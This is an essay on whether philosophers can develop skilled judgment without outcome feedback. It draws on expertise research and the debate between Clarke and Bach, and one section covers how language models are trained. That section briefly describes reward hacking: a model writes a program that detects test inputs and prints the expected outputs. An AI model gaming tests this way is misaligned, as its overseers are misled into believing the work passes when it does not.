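# Whether Philosophical Judgment Can Be Learned Without Feedback

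## How practice and feedback produce skilled judgment

Philosophical judgment is the ability to reach correct, or at least better supported, answers to questions that neither observation nor calculation settles. Such questions include whether a person in some odd situation knows something or merely believes it, and which premise to reject when plausible premises lead to an absurd conclusion. Philosophers practise on these questions for decades, but whether practice makes their answers more accurate is in dispute, because the questions rarely acquire an agreed answer to check theirs against. The dispute now extends to AI systems, which developers train using a signal that separates better answers from worse ones. It is unclear what that signal would be in philosophy, or whether a system could become good at the subject without one.

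Most of what psychologists know about skilled judgment comes from work in which people find out whether they were right. Nurses in neonatal intensive care, for example, can sometimes tell that an infant is developing a life-threatening infection before the blood test comes back positive. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) describes a study of these nurses by Crandall and Getchell-Reiter. The nurses could not at first explain how they did it, but the researchers identified a set of cues by going through particular incidents with them. Some of these cues had not yet appeared in the medical or nursing literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. The nurses had therefore learned real signs of infection that nobody had taught them. They could do so because a nurse who suspects an infection soon finds out whether the infant has one.

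In a stock philosophical example, a woman reads the correct time from a clock, unaware that it stopped exactly twelve hours earlier. A philosopher who considers the example judges that she does not know what time it is. Philosophers call such verdicts case judgments, or intuitions, and much of philosophy relies on them. The philosopher could judge ten thousand such cases over a career without ever getting a result, such as a blood test gives a doctor, that shows whether a verdict was right.

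The nurse gets outcome feedback, which is information from the world that shows whether a judgment was right, whereas the philosopher gets only other people's opinions. Some philosophers use this difference to argue against their own profession's expertise. Their argument, known as the developmental challenge, relies heavily on the psychology of how skill develops.

### Intuition as recognition

Formative experiences led Kahneman and Klein to opposite views of expert intuition. As a young man, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. He felt strongly that he was getting to know each candidate and could predict how well the man would do. Statistics from the officer school later showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value, yet he felt just as much insight into each new candidate. He named this the illusion of validity. Klein studied fireground commanders,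 the officers who direct firefighting crews at the scene. He and his colleagues expected commanders under time pressure to compare perhaps two courses of action, but the commanders usually thought of only one. They imagined carrying it out to see whether it would work, adjusted it if it had a flaw, and considered the next most plausible option only if they could not fix the first. This worked well enough that Klein spent much of his career promoting reliance on expert intuition.

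Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein expected to disagree, and subtitled their article *A Failure to Disagree*. Their shared view starts from a definition by Herbert Simon, who had studied chess players. A situation supplies a cue, the cue gives the expert access to information stored in memory, and that information supplies the answer. "Intuition is nothing more and nothing less than recognition," Simon wrote. He and William Chase estimated that a chess master can recognize 50,000 to 100,000 patterns on sight. *Expertise in Decision Making* (Larrick and Feiler, 2015) describes an experiment of theirs that supports the idea. After glancing at a board, masters can reconstruct a position from a real game far better than novices can, but the advantage disappears when the experimenters scatter the pieces at random. Masters do better on real positions because they have seen those positions or similar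 ones before, not because they have better memory in general.

On this account, the nurse's hunch is in principle the same kind of ability as a child's recognition that an animal is a dog. Neither the nurse nor the child can list the cues. But the account also implies that intuition has limits, since nobody can recognize a pattern that does not exist or that they have had no chance to learn.

### The two conditions

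Kahneman and Klein give two necessary conditions for skilled intuition. The first is a high-validity environment, where observable cues are reliably associated with outcomes. The second is an adequate opportunity to learn those cues, which for them means prolonged practice with rapid, unequivocal feedback.

Burning buildings and sick infants meet the first condition. A house about to collapse very probably gives some early sign, even if no one has yet put it into words. Stock prices do not meet the condition, because if public information showed that a share was about to rise, buyers would already have bid up the price, leaving little for a stock picker to recognize. Kahneman and Klein put long-term political forecasting in the same class. Philip Tetlock collected forecasts of political events from highly educated and experienced specialists for about fifteen years, and over the long term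 the specialists did no better than untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein attribute this to the task rather than to the forecasters. They ask the reader to imagine that the three fertilized eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female. The twentieth century would have gone very differently, and no one could have predicted how, however much they had studied.

An activity can have high validity even when its outcomes are uncertain. Poker does, because a skilled player can identify favourable bets and profit from them over time, despite losing many individual hands.

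Even when an environment is regular, a person may not have had the opportunity to learn its regularities. Kahneman and Klein give the example of firefighters in a skyscraper whose structural supports have lost their heat shielding. The physics is as regular as in any other fire, but the crew has never had a chance to learn it. Weather forecasters are at the favourable extreme, since they make a prediction each day and learn within about 24 hours whether it rained. Larrick and Feiler cite a 1977 study in which it rained on 90% of the occasions when forecasters had given a 90% chance. The forecasters were nearly perfectly calibrated, meaning that their stated confidence matched how often they were right. On many other tasks, people who say they are 90% sure are right about 70% of the time.

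Larrick and Feiler treat feedback and predictability as separate limits, a distinction that is useful when thinking about philosophy. Someone guessing coin flips gets immediate, perfect feedback but cannot learn from it, because the flips are unpredictable. A clinical psychologist's patient may well have a definite condition, but the psychologist may never find out for certain what it is. Philosophers are like the coin guesser in the view of someone who thinks there are no facts about what counts as knowledge. Someone who thinks there are such facts, and that the details of a story bear on them in regular ways, will compare philosophers to the psychologist and see poor feedback as their only problem. This second view is much more hopeful, because people can sometimes improve feedback but cannot make a coin predictable.

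Individuals do not need to gather all their feedback themselves. As Larrick and Feiler point out, nobody has to discover which mushrooms are poisonous by eating them, because earlier generations did so and passed on the result. Medical students likewise start from thousands of past studies. A profession might in this way accumulate skill that none of its members could have acquired alone. But collective learning still requires someone to observe outcomes, as people did when others ate poisonous mushrooms and fell ill. Professions can also pass on mistakes, as doctors did with bloodletting for centuries.

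### Why confidence does not help

Research on expertise gives little support for trusting a judgment about a philosophical case because it seems obvious. According to Kahneman and Klein, people cannot tell from how an intuition feels whether it comes from skill or from a crude mental shortcut. Both kinds of intuition come quickly and without effort, and both feel right.

One example is a puzzle by Shane Frederick. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. How much does the ball cost? Nearly everyone thinks of 10 cents, but a few seconds of arithmetic will confirm that the correct answer is 5 cents. About half the students at MIT, Princeton and Harvard got it wrong, as did around 90% at somewhat less selective universities.

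Confidence often depends on how well information fits together, whatever its quality. Thin, repetitive evidence can therefore produce a very firm conviction. Larrick and Feiler describe an astrologer who reasons consistently and even eloquently about the stars and human character, but whose predictions don't correspond to reality. This is uncomfortable for philosophers, who admire positions in large part for their coherence. Coherent philosophical views may still be true, and incoherent ones are certainly worse, but the feeling that a view is coherent cannot replace a record of having been right.

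Kahneman and Klein think it is safer to judge an intuition by the person's history than by how the intuition feels. That history includes what the environment was like and what chance the person had to learn its regularities. They do allow experts one kind of self-knowledge. A good physician can often tell that a case fits no familiar category and needs a slower search. But the physician is then noticing a feature of the patient, which is different from noticing that one's own hunch has a poor source.

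### Which professions have it

Before Kahneman and Klein, Shanteau (1992) had looked for the conditions of expertise in the task. *Competence in experts* observed that two groups of researchers were reaching opposite conclusions about experts, and attributed this to the fields they had chosen to study. Decision researchers mostly studied people who judge human behaviour, such as clinical psychologists, and found their judgment poor. Cognitive psychologists studied people in static domains such as physics and found them impressive.

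Shanteau listed fields in which experienced practitioners did well and fields in which they did poorly. The first list included chess, mathematics, physics, astronomy, accountancy, insurance analysis, photo interpretation, test flying, and the judging of livestock, soil and grain. The second included psychiatry, clinical psychology, stockbroking, intelligence analysis, court judging, personnel selection and college admissions. Shanteau then asked which features of the tasks distinguished the two lists.

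| Experts tend to do well when | Experts tend to do poorly when |
|---|---|
| feedback is available | feedback is unavailable |
| the task repeats | each case is unique |
| the problem is fairly predictable | the problem is less predictable |
| the thing they judge stays the same | it keeps changing |
| they judge objects | they judge behaviour |
| objective analysis is possible | only subjective analysis is possible |
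| the problem breaks down into parts | it does not break down |
| experts agree about what they are looking at | experts disagree about it |
| people expect some errors | people expect few errors |
| decision aids are common | decision aids are rare |

Philosophers appear on neither list, and the table does not clearly classify them. Thought experiments are static, since the story of the stopped clock is the same at every reading. Arguments can be broken down into premises and steps, and versions of the same case recur. But philosophers get no outcome feedback, and they often disagree about what a given case is an example of.

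Philosophy resembles two of the professions, one from each list. Mathematicians are on the good list, although no event confirms a theorem the way rain confirms a forecast. Other people can check their proofs line by line, which suggests that a field can do without outcomes if it has a reliable way to detect mistakes. Court judges are on the bad list, and applying a contested principle to an unusual case is rather like doing philosophy. Neither resemblance settles whether philosophers can develop skilled judgment. Some features in the table may be results of expertise as well as causes, since a field that gets good at something tends to build decision aids and agree on its terms. A field might therefore move from the right-hand column to the left. Thomas and Lawrence (2018), in *Assessment of expert performance compared across professional domains*, also use characteristics of the task to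 explain why experts in different fields differ in skill.

In field studies like Klein's, researchers commonly rely on peers' judgment to decide who is an expert, which is risky where nobody can check whether the peers are right either.

### Skill at part of a job

Nurses, physicians and auditors appear on both of Shanteau's lists because they showed skill at some tasks and little at others. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and consider it the norm among professionals. An auditor may be reliable on accounts receivable but much less so on signs of fraud. Weather forecasters predict temperature better than hail.

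Experts can sometimes answer one question well but not another that sounds almost the same. A financial analyst has many good cues for estimating what a company is worth, but cannot reliably say whether its stock will go up, because the market price already reflects what competent analysts know. Larrick and Feiler find the same split in American football, where pundits can set a reasonable point spread for a game but cannot predict which team will beat the spread.

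Kahneman thinks uneven feedback helps explain the illusion of validity. Professionals get ample feedback on their short-term tasks, and their confidence in those tasks is justified. Feedback on their long-term tasks is late, sparse and ambiguous, so the same confidence can spread to those tasks unchecked. Both professionals and onlookers find it hard to see where the real skill stops.

Expertise in philosophy seems likely to be fractionated, with philosophers skilled at some of their tasks but not others. A philosopher who has taught logic for twenty years has had many mistakes in inference exposed, and may well be very good at spotting an invalid step or an unstated premise. Philosophers can also practise working out what a consistent defender of a theory would have to say about a new case, and can check their answers. Neither skill automatically makes them better at deciding whether the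 theory is true, which is the task on which it is hardest to claim that they get feedback. So the question of whether philosophers are experts is probably too broad, and needs to be asked about each task separately.

### When feedback teaches the wrong lesson

Misleading feedback can do more damage than missing feedback, which leaves a person ignorant. The physician and essayist Lewis Thomas told of a doctor in an early twentieth-century New York hospital who was famous for diagnosing typhoid fever before anyone else could see it. The doctor believed that the tongue held the crucial signs, so he went from bed to bed feeling patients' tongues. Time after time, patients he had picked out came down with typhoid. This seemed to confirm his diagnoses, but he was giving them the disease because he did not wash his hands between patients.

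This doctor had both practice and prompt feedback, since he made many predictions and soon learned the result of each, but every result strengthened a false theory. The psychologist Robin Hogarth used the story to introduce the idea of a wicked environment, where feedback is missing or misleading and people learn the wrong lessons from experience. In a kind environment, feedback is accurate and timely. Hogarth (2002), in *Deciding analytically or trusting your intuition?*, observes that some feedback only makes people more confident in wrong beliefs.

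*The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) makes Hogarth's earlier distinction more exact by separating the setting in which a person learns from the setting in which the person applies the lesson. The environment is kind if the information in the two settings matches, apart from random noise, and wicked if it differs systematically. For example, a personnel manager who hires only applicants with high test scores never sees how the low scorers would have performed, and so cannot tell whether the test works. If the company also gives its new hires excellent mentors, they will do well and the test will look better than it is. A larger sample may not help, because the error comes from how the manager gets the sample. In the most extreme case, the two settings have nothing in common, as when a manager judges candidates by looks that are unrelated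 to performance.

Real professions are seldom wholly kind learning environments. *Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians' medical expertise*, a 2023 review, notes that a doctor who gets a diagnosis wrong may never hear of it, because the patient goes elsewhere or nobody finds the right answer. Some physicians learn of their errors from a malpractice subpoena or a chance meeting with a colleague. Medicine is still a fairly high-validity field, so skill evidently doesn't require complete feedback.

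A philosopher's learning setting consists largely of other philosophers, such as teachers who mark essays, referees, and audiences at talks. The target is the truth about the question. Applying Hogarth and colleagues' account means asking how closely the two match. If philosophers tend to approve of arguments because the arguments are good, their approval carries information and the setting may be tolerably kind. If they approve of whatever resembles their own training, a student could, like the typhoid doctor, receive years of encouraging feedback on mistaken judgments, and this would feel much the same as being encouraged for good ones.

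### Where a language model gets its learning signal

An algorithm may learn from an environment too noisy to teach a person, because people are inconsistent and miss weak regularities that a statistical procedure can pick up. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in medicine and clinical psychology, that compared professionals' judgments with those of simple formulas. The formulas were more accurate in 63 studies, about as accurate in 65, and less accurate in eight. But Kahneman and Klein's conditions for building such an algorithm include a reliable and measurable criterion for what the right answer was in past cases, which philosophy has trouble supplying.

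A language model, the kind of AI system behind today's chatbots, learns from several kinds of feedback. In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large corpus. It assigns a probability to every possible next piece. The training procedure then computes a penalty, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the piece that actually came next. A probability of one half gives a penalty of about 0.7, and a probability of one in a hundred gives a penalty of about 4.6. The procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly to reduce the penalty, and repeats this many times.

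Pretraining is about as kind a learning environment for prediction as one could design, because feedback is immediate, exact and practically unlimited. That feedback is about which words a writer used. In philosophy, it would come from the books, papers and online arguments in the corpus, and would reward a model for predicting how a philosopher continues a paragraph, whether or not the philosopher was right. A model might still pick up good reasoning, since good reasoning helps to predict the text of people who reason well, but training would equally reward it for picking up their characteristic errors.

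Developers usually go on to train the language model on human preference ratings, in which people compare two answers to the same request and mark the better one. In a common version, developers use these comparisons to fit a second model, called a reward model, that scores each answer. If the first answer scores *d* points higher than the second, the predicted chance that a rater prefers it is 1/(1 + e^(−*d*)), which is 50% when the scores are equal and about 88% when the gap is 2. Developers then train the language model to produce answers that score highly. The ratings are opinions, so they are not outcome feedback. For philosophical arguments, the raters would presumably be philosophers, and the ratings could be no more trustworthy than their judgment.

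The remaining source is the verifiable reward, a training signal that a computer calculates by checking an answer. The model attempts a programming problem many times, a set of tests runs on each attempt, and training makes the kinds of attempt that passed more likely. In mathematics, a proof checker can replace the tests. The check does not depend on anyone's opinion of the particular answer, though people chose the tests. A model may also learn to score well by exploiting flaws in the signal, which is called reward hacking. For example, it may write a program that recognizes the test inputs and prints the expected outputs.

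To use verifiable rewards in philosophy, someone would have to identify the parts of the work that a computer can check. A proof checker can already establish whether an argument's conclusion follows from its premises, once a person has written the argument in a formal language. It cannot establish whether the premises are true or whether the formal version captures what the original author meant. It also cannot determine whether someone who reads the correct time from a stopped clock knows the time, unless a person first supplies a definition of knowledge.

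## The case that philosophers lack the feedback that skill requires

In the early 2000s, experimental philosophers began putting thought experiments to ordinary people, mostly undergraduates, and found that their judgments shifted with things that should make no difference. In one thought experiment, Mr Truetemp's altered brain gives him correct beliefs about the temperature, but he has no idea why he has them. Swain, Alexander and Weinberg reported in 2008 that people were more willing to say he knows the temperature after reading a clear case of someone not knowing something, and less willing after reading a clear case of knowledge. Weinberg, Nichols and Stich had earlier reported differences between cultural groups, which Seyedsayamdost could not reproduce in 2015. But the order effect was a problem by itself, because reading order cannot change whether Truetemp knows the temperature.

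Philosophers had reason to worry, because they test theories against such judgments and would find it hard to stop. *How To Think About Philosophical Methodology* notes that it is unclear what else could justify people's most basic beliefs about morality or logic. Many philosophers answered with the expertise defence, which holds that lay people's unstable judgments about cases do not count against those of trained philosophers. Steven Hales, quoted in Buckwalter's *Intuition Fail* (2014), wrote that professionals' intuitions are "much more reliable" than those of inexperienced students or the public.

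The expertise defence usually rests on an analogy. Rini, in *Analogies, moral intuitions, and the expertise defence*, cites Kirk Ludwig's comparison with mathematics, where nobody distrusts the experts just because ordinary people have poor intuitions about infinity. Timothy Williamson preferred a comparison with physics, where researchers do not stop work to study their own laboratory skills whenever someone shows that untrained undergraduates are bad at experiments. He thought it would be foolish for philosophers to change an established method on similar evidence. On this view, philosophers may presume that they are better than untrained people at thought experiments until a critic shows otherwise.

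Experimenters have since challenged the presumption by testing professional philosophers for the same distortions. But Michael Devitt pointed out that the defence only needs philosophers to be better in general, even if irrelevant factors sway them just as much. Bach, in *Why the Empirical Study of Non-Philosophical Expertise Does Not Undermine the Status*, gives a parallel from chess. Masters who have just worked on an unrelated problem will often abandon the correct solution to the next one, yet no one doubts that they understand chess better than beginners. Critics therefore needed an argument about accuracy as well as stability, and they found one in research on how skill develops.

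### Three things philosophers might have learned

Weinberg, Gonnerman and colleagues (2010), in *Are philosophers expert intuiters?*, treated the expertise defence as an empirical claim about what training does to people. According to Schroer and Schroer, in *Two potential problems with philosophical intuitions*, Weinberg and colleagues drew three lessons from the psychology. In many fields, long training does not make judgments more reliable. Even real expertise does not automatically remove order effects or cultural bias. And experts often cannot transfer a skill from their narrow speciality to a task that looks similar. Weinberg and colleagues then examined three things that philosophers might have and other people lack.

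One possible advantage of philosophical training is a better set of concepts. Experts in some fields sort problems by features that beginners overlook, and perhaps a philosopher who reads about the stopped clock notices the luck in the woman's true belief while a student focuses on the clock. But there are many ways of sorting cases, and a person can become fluent in a bad one. Livestock judges and chess players refine their concepts by judging a huge number of cases and quickly getting a clear verdict on each. Weinberg and colleagues found nothing comparable in a philosopher's training that would make concepts more accurate.

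Another possibility is that philosophers have mastered well-established theories and apply them, perhaps unconsciously, when they judge a case. This would explain why their verdicts come quickly and seem principled. But the verdicts would then be only as good as the theories, which would themselves need some history of correction. Weinberg and colleagues acknowledge a few successes, such as the distinction between using a word and mentioning it, but consider them exceptions. Circularity is also a danger, because a verdict that a theory produced is poor evidence for that theory. Schroer and Schroer take conflicts among philosophers' intuitions as some evidence that theory has shaped at least some of those intuitions.

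The remaining candidate is practical skill with hypothetical cases, such as keeping track of what a story stipulates and ignoring what is irrelevant. This is probably the most plausible of the three, and the sceptic can concede much of it. Schroer and Schroer describe students who are asked whether people could be morally responsible if determinism were true, meaning that earlier events and the laws of nature fix everything that happens. Many students confuse determinism with fatalism, or imagine that it would bypass their conscious desires, and so answer a different question. Trained philosophers are much less likely to make these mistakes.

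But someone can understand a question perfectly and still answer it wrongly. Schroer and Schroer therefore treat freedom from muddle as necessary but not sufficient for reliable intuition. They say the same about a 2010 study by Livengood and colleagues, which found philosophers more reflective than other people, including those with advanced degrees in other subjects. Reflectiveness might well help, but the study did not measure whether philosophers' intuitions were right. The research on transfer is also a reason for caution, because being careful with arguments and texts is a different task from judging cases correctly.

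### Clarke's argument from other professions

Steve Clarke turned these doubts into an explicit argument, which gave the developmental challenge its name. In outline, Clarke (2013), in *Intuitions as Evidence, Philosophical Expertise and the Developmental Challenge*, argues as follows:

1. Researchers have examined a significant number of fields in which professionals acquired accurate intuitions, and in all of them the professionals had clear, reliable and timely feedback to learn from.
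2. Philosophers do not have clear, reliable and timely feedback on their intuitions.
3. Therefore, professional philosophers are very unlikely to have acquired accurate professional intuitions.

The argument is an inductive generalisation, as Bach points out. It extends a pattern from professions that psychologists have measured to one they have not, so both premises could be true and the conclusion false. Experts in professions with poor feedback generally do no better than novices, which further supports the first premise. Kahneman and Klein's account of intuition as learned recognition also supplies a mechanism, so the argument does not depend on the correlation alone.

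Clarke supports the second premise by contrasting philosophers with nurses, who learn whether a patient they were worried about has a heart attack. Clarke writes, "We cannot directly discover what knowledge really is or what morality really demands."

### No record of having been right

Jesper Ryberg, also writing in 2013, concentrated on moral philosophy. He suggested testing whether an expert's intuitions come from experience by looking at how beginners respond. A beginner shown a hard chess position will have only a vague feeling about it, or none, but someone who has never studied philosophy will usually have a strong opinion about a hard moral dilemma at once. Ryberg took this as a sign that moral philosophers' intuitions do not come from their special experience. The test is weak because, as Rini observes, people also readily diagnose their own illnesses and pronounce on the guilt of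 defendants, which hardly shows that doctors and judges have no expertise.

Ryberg's other point, which is much harder to answer, is that experience can turn into expertise only if there is some standard for whether attempts go well or badly. Mathematicians can check whether a proof is valid, and chess players can see whether they won. A moral philosopher will have made many intuitive judgments but has no record of which ones were correct.

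*Expecting Moral Philosophers to be Reliable* (Andow 2015) gives an example, although it defends philosophers against Ryberg. A bomb is about to kill every living thing instantly and painlessly. Someone can stop it by pressing a button, which will also cure all disease and end poverty. Most people will think it permissible to press the button. If they are right, this counts against negative utilitarianism, the theory that morality is a matter of reducing suffering, since a lifeless universe contains no suffering. If a philosopher rejects the theory for this reason at the age of thirty, nothing that happens over the next forty years will show that the rejection was correct. In Ryberg's view, the intuition is often what justifies rejecting the theory, and there is no separate standard for checking the intuition.

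Philosophers have a deeper problem with feedback than stock pickers or parole boards do. Bach (2019), in *In Defence of Armchair Expertise*, notes that experts in the unreliable professions usually know what would count as a mistake. A forecaster who predicts lasting peace understands that a world war would refute the forecast. Parole officials know what reoffending is, but they may learn of it years later or never. Better records would help both. But a physicalist, who thinks the mind is wholly physical, and a dualist, who denies it, need not disagree about any future event. They disagree about which of the facts already available settle the matter, so recording their judgments would not help unless they first agreed on what counts as a mistake.

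Bach develops this into a tighter argument than Clarke's, in order to answer it. If philosophers generally produce more accurate theories than novices, they must have had enough direct feedback. They can have had such feedback only if they, or whoever trained them, can recognize an accurate theory. Neither they nor their trainers can, so their theories are not generally more accurate. The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise. The last premise looks hard to deny, because if philosophers could tell which theory of knowledge was correct, they would disagree about knowledge much less.

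General agreement among philosophers would not provide feedback on whether their theories are true. Bach imagines a quack who gives pupils prompt and accurate correction on how to apply snake oil. The pupils become very good at following the rules of snake-oil medicine, but their patients are no better off. Prizes and posts at good universities do not provide the missing feedback either, unless there is independent reason to think they go to people whose theories are true.

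### From snap verdicts to whole theories

The research behind the challenge is about learning from experience in general, so it may also apply to philosophers who give up quick intuitions and rely on slow, careful theorizing. Robyn Dawes, a psychologist and critic of clinical expertise whom Bach quotes, held that people need immediate and correct feedback to learn anything from experience, whether a motor skill or a concept. If he was right, people who build theories need such feedback as much as people who make snap judgments, at least insofar as they are supposed to improve through practice.

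Theories and verdicts also depend on each other. Many philosophers and psychologists think that an intuition comes from a theory the person has absorbed. If so, doubting the theory means doubting the intuition too. Conversely, if the verdict about the button is mistaken, a philosopher who used it to reject negative utilitarianism may have rejected a true theory, and every later argument that assumes the theory is false repeats the mistake. Philosophers who reason carefully will notice an invalid step, but they are not especially able to notice that a verdict they started from is false.

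### Why nobody practises

Andow has since asked why nobody practises making case judgments if training sharpens them, a question that is uncomfortable for defenders of expertise. Musicians practise scales, and mathematics students work through sets of equations. Philosophy students practise writing essays and testing arguments for validity. They also meet many thought experiments, but always as part of some debate, never as a set of exercises meant to improve their judgment of cases.

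Andow considers several excuses for not drilling students' intuitions. Students may get enough informal practice from ordinary philosophical work, or they may gain so little from drills that their time is better spent on other things. He finds these excuses odd coming from people who regard intuitions as a main source of evidence in philosophy. It is also strange to hold that ordinary training improves intuitions enough to boast about while concentrated practice would add almost nothing. He suspects that most philosophers do not really believe that training improves intuitions. When first-year students give unexpected verdicts, for instance, their teachers seldom conclude that the students' intuitions are faulty. Teachers may even want intuitions that theory has not influenced, in which case they can hardly also appeal to the superior intuitions of people with doctorates.

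Philosophers' secret beliefs are not evidence about whether their training works, and Andow himself thinks they get enough indirect feedback to improve somewhat. His question is still useful to the sceptic, because the developmental challenge suggests a simple answer. A book of chess problems has solutions at the back, but a book of thought experiments could only print its author's opinions there, so a student who drilled with it would learn to agree with the author.

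### No evidence of skill, or evidence of no skill

These arguments support two different conclusions. The modest one, which Weinberg and colleagues draw, is that there is no good evidence that philosophical training makes case judgments more accurate, so philosophers should stop citing their expertise to dismiss the experiments. This conclusion requires showing that the available evidence does not support the expertise defence and that its defenders owe some evidence. Williamson would deny the second point, since he regards philosophy as a fairly normal academic discipline whose practitioners deserve the usual presumption of skill. Weinberg and colleagues have a good reply. Authorities in most fields believe that they get enough feedback, and the research has found many of them wrong, even in highly respected fields. So the fact that a profession looks normal and its members trust their training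 is a weak reason to presume that they are skilled.

Someone can accept all this and still think it quite possible that philosophers are experts. Clarke concludes that they are very unlikely to be, and recommends that they avoid appealing to intuitions as evidence. Even if Clarke is right, their verdicts may still be true. Philosophers, like nearly everyone else, may be right that the woman with the stopped clock does not know the time, without their training being the reason.

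The modest conclusion requires only that no one has yet identified adequate feedback in philosophy, but the strong conclusion requires the critic to show that philosophers lack it. It also requires philosophy to resemble the professions in the sample closely enough for the pattern to carry over. Most of the damaging studies concern people who make predictions, and Bach objects that analysing a concept is a different kind of task. If Bach is right, poor results among stockbrokers and parole boards are only weak evidence about philosophers, although philosophers would still have to explain how they learn.

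## The case that philosophy supplies feedback of its own

Professionals in other fields acquired accurate intuitions from clear and timely feedback, and Clarke inferred from this that philosophers probably lack accurate intuitions. Theodore Bach gives the most detailed reply, in two papers. In one, he argues that research on nurses, stock pickers and parole boards cannot support a conclusion about philosophers. In the other, he describes the feedback he thinks philosophers do get. His criticism of the research is easier to accept than his account of the feedback, and a reader may well accept only the criticism.

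### Whether research on other professions applies

Bach's main complaint is about the kind of work psychologists studied. Weinberg and colleagues relied heavily on a review by Camerer and Johnson about experts who make predictions. Other standard studies dealt with forecasts of the economy, graduate students' success and parole violations. Some research covers people who intervene and watch the result, like a paramedic who gives aspirin to prevent a heart attack and soon learns whether it worked. Clarke also drew on Robyn Dawes, who compared clinical psychology with laboratory experiments on sorting cards. In these experiments, subjects have to guess the experimenter's rule, for example that blue triangles go to the left. They can work it out if they hear "correct" or "incorrect" after each card, but they struggle if they hear nothing.

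In all these tasks, success means predicting a system or following its rules, so useful feedback comes from the system. Bach thinks that philosophers mostly do something else. Psychological egoists, for example, hold that people only ever act out of self-interest. They can accept that a soldier might throw himself on a grenade to save his comrades, because they have a self-interested explanation for it. They disagree with their opponents about which kind of explanation fits best with the rest of psychology and biology. The card sorter is a poor model for a different reason. Someone can learn the experimenter's rule, just as astrology students learn to sort the sky into twelve signs, without learning whether the rule is worth having, which is what a philosopher would want to know.

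This weakens Clarke's generalisation, but it does not show that philosophers have any skill. To improve, people need some information about whether they have succeeded, whatever counts as success. Bach disputes only the claim that this information has to come from an event in the world. The egoism example might even worry a defender of philosophy, since experience will not correct a theory that fits both the selfish soldier and the selfless one.

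Another objection is that psychologists often call experts poor because a formula beat them. Pennsylvania put parole decisions through four stages of expert judgment, ending with the parole board. A formula with three variables (previous convictions, type of offence and violations of prison rules) predicted reoffending significantly better than the experts did. But somebody first had to realise that those three things mattered. Dawes, a severe critic of experts, thought their special skill was knowing what to look for. Philosophers are usually still arguing about what to look for, so there is no formula to compare them with. Experts who lose to a formula may still beat novices, as some professional stock pickers do.

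That answers only some of the evidence against experts. Tetlock's political specialists did no better over the long term than newspaper readers, who are novices.

Bach's most interesting evidence concerns skills that experts seem to have even where feedback is poor. In a 1972 study by Einhorn, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, coded features of each biopsy, and then rated the overall severity of the disease. All the patients died, and the ratings had practically no correlation with how long they had lived. But a statistical combination of the features the doctors had coded did predict survival. The doctors could therefore identify relevant features, even though they could not combine them into a rating that predicted survival.

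Bach compares the doctors' success in judging individual features to what philosophers do when they ask, for example, whether quantum theory bears on free will. The comparison is reasonable, but the study also supports the sceptic. A philosopher who weighs many considerations and then accepts a theory is doing something very like giving an overall rating, which the doctors did badly. Einhorn also needed the survival times, both to combine the features and to discover that they were useful, and philosophers have no equivalent.

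Learning by comparison is a better example, because it can happen without feedback. A student with a probability problem about crude oil sales may be reminded of a problem about the density of crude oil, which has the same subject, or of one about soil erosion, which has the same structure. Experts are more likely than beginners to be reminded of the one with the same structure. Work by Kotovsky and Gentner indicates that learners come to notice shared structure by comparing examples, even if nobody corrects them. Philosophers constantly compare cases and arguments, so they probably get better at noticing shared structure too. But, as Bach concedes, this skill helps them only if the ideas they take from one problem and apply to another are true.

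His other examples are less convincing. Stock analysts are better than novices at judging how a chief executive's death will affect a share price, and Klein's fire commanders could work out in their heads how to free someone from a car. Philosophers also judge rare and imaginary cases, but the analysts could learn from how share prices moved, and the commanders from whether rescues succeeded.

### Skill with the tools and skill with the answers

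Bach distinguishes two kinds of philosophical expertise. Procedural expertise is skill with the philosopher's tools, including logic, the analysis of arguments, the use of distinctions and knowledge of the subject's history. Teachers constantly correct students on these things, which Bach thinks explains how philosophers become better at them than novices. Procedural expertise does not guarantee content expertise, which is the ability to develop and recognise accurate theories.

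Philosophers have a saying that one philosopher's modus ponens is another's modus tollens. Suppose two philosophers agree that if nobody could ever have acted otherwise, then nobody deserves blame. One is convinced that nobody could have acted otherwise, and concludes that nobody deserves blame. The other is convinced that some people do deserve blame, and concludes that some people could have acted otherwise. Both inferences are valid, so skill in logic won't settle the disagreement. Jon Williamson suggests in *One Philosopher's Modus Ponens Is Another's Modus Tollens* that appealing to normal informal standards of what is reasonable can sometimes help.

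The sceptic's argument against content expertise was that if philosophers could recognise the right theory of knowledge, they would surely disagree about it less. Bach replies that disagreement shows only that the profession as a whole does not know which theories are right. Some of its members still might, he argues, just as jazz flautists can play the jazz flute although jazz musicians as a group cannot. He thinks the reliable group might be 10% of philosophers or 70%, and that either way philosophers will on average have more accurate theories than novices.

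That conclusion depends on how bad the other philosophers are. Suppose that novices pick the best theory 30% of the time, and that a reliable tenth of philosophers pick it 80% of the time. If the rest manage 25%, the profession averages 30.5%, barely better than the novices. If the rest manage only 20%, perhaps because they trained in a mistaken school, the average falls to 26%. Bach accepts that hidden institutional pressures or intellectual fashions may have left most graduates worse at recognising a good theory than people who never studied philosophy. He also accepts that the reliable philosophers are much harder to identify than the flautists, whom anyone can identify by listening.

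### Simplicity and unifying power as signals

Bach explains how the reliable philosophers could have learned by appealing to theoretical virtues, such as simplicity, explanatory power and unifying power, which is the ability to explain with one idea what previously needed several. Many philosophers and scientists treat these virtues as signs that a theory is true. Bach argues that they are because properties come in stable clusters, and a theory that picks out a real cluster will explain a lot. Aristotle grouped together everything beyond the moon's orbit, but little followed from the grouping, which was a sign that it did not correspond to a real kind of thing. A philosopher could therefore get feedback from the armchair by noticing that a revised theory explains more with fewer ideas.

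His worked example is about functions. Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise, but only the pumping is their function. According to Ruth Millikan, a thing's proper function is roughly what its ancestors did that helps explain why they multiplied. Pumping blood kept animals alive long enough to produce offspring with hearts, whereas the noise made no difference. Robert Cummins looked instead at what a part does now. He analyzed a part's function as roughly its contribution to some capacity of the larger system, such as the body's capacity to circulate oxygen.

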